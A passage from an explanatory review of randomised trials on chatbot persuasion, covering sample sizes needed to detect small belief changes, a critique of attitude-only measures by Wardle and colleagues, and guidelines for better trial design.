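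| Ash and colleagues, quiz from memory | about 585 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Melumad and Yun, second experiment | about 990 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

None of these studies could reliably detect a difference of 0.05. The UK trial could detect slightly smaller differences than the table suggests because each person rated many statements. Its published interval implies a minimum of about 0.09, or more if that interval is too narrow.

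Good measures of people's views before an experiment can make up for a smaller sample. Velez and colleagues could detect an effect of about 0.05 with 2,566 people in total because they had already asked each person about a universal basic income six times.

Showing that two tools are equivalent takes slightly more people than detecting a difference. Even if the true difference were zero, researchers would need about 6,900 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that it lies between −0.05 and 0.05, or about 2,500 with the earlier measure.

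Long-term studies need far more participants. If half of an effect fades before the follow-up, a trial needs four times as many people to detect what is left. For an initial difference of 0.05 standard deviations, that would be about 25,000 people per group. Adjusting for an earlier measure of belief would reduce this to about 9,000 if the earlier and later measures still correlate at 0.8, but a correlation that high becomes less likely as time passes.

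Detecting such small differences is arguably not worth the expense. If only a difference of 0.2 or more would matter, a study needs about 390 people per group, and the UK trial easily had enough.

### Is a change in belief the right thing to measure?

In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object that trials reduce persuasion to a short-term change in attitude. They argue that how people respond to a chatbot depends on what they think it is, how they imagine it works and whether they know how to check its claims. Most trials don't measure these factors.

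Wardle and colleagues draw their evidence from the conversations in the 2024 experiments on conspiracy beliefs by Costello, Pennycook and Rand. Some people who resisted the chatbot treated it as naive, for example because it trusted official sources. Others were angry, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may leave with stronger beliefs or a lasting distrust of chatbots. An average fall in belief would hide these effects.

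This is a good reason to look beyond averages, but transcripts can't show whether the conversations made anyone more certain of their beliefs. An angry participant might have become just as certain after an irrelevant chat. To find out, researchers would have to compare how many people became more certain in each group.

Wardle and colleagues also argue that researchers can't control the treatment in these trials, because one short prompt produced 1.4 million words of chatbot text, different for every participant. That makes it hard to tell what persuaded people, but it doesn't invalidate the average effect. Trials of counselling have the same problem, since every session is different. Researchers can vary the prompt to help identify what persuades people, as in *Just the Facts*, where removing the evidence made far more difference than changing the tone or the stated purpose.

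Some trials measure more than attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* also examined behaviour, and in one of their experiments with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to charity. People may still give to please the researchers, but doing so costs them money, unlike ticking a box.

Wardle and colleagues accept that randomised trials are still essential, but want researchers to add longer studies, interviews and close reading of the conversations. Longer studies also need a comparison group, because without one researchers can't tell whether a chatbot caused a change such as the decline in accuracy that Rani and colleagues found. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for improving the trials themselves. It covers problems such as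 contamination, which occurs when people in one group also get the other group's treatment. In a trial comparing chat with search, this would happen if people in the search group read AI summaries.
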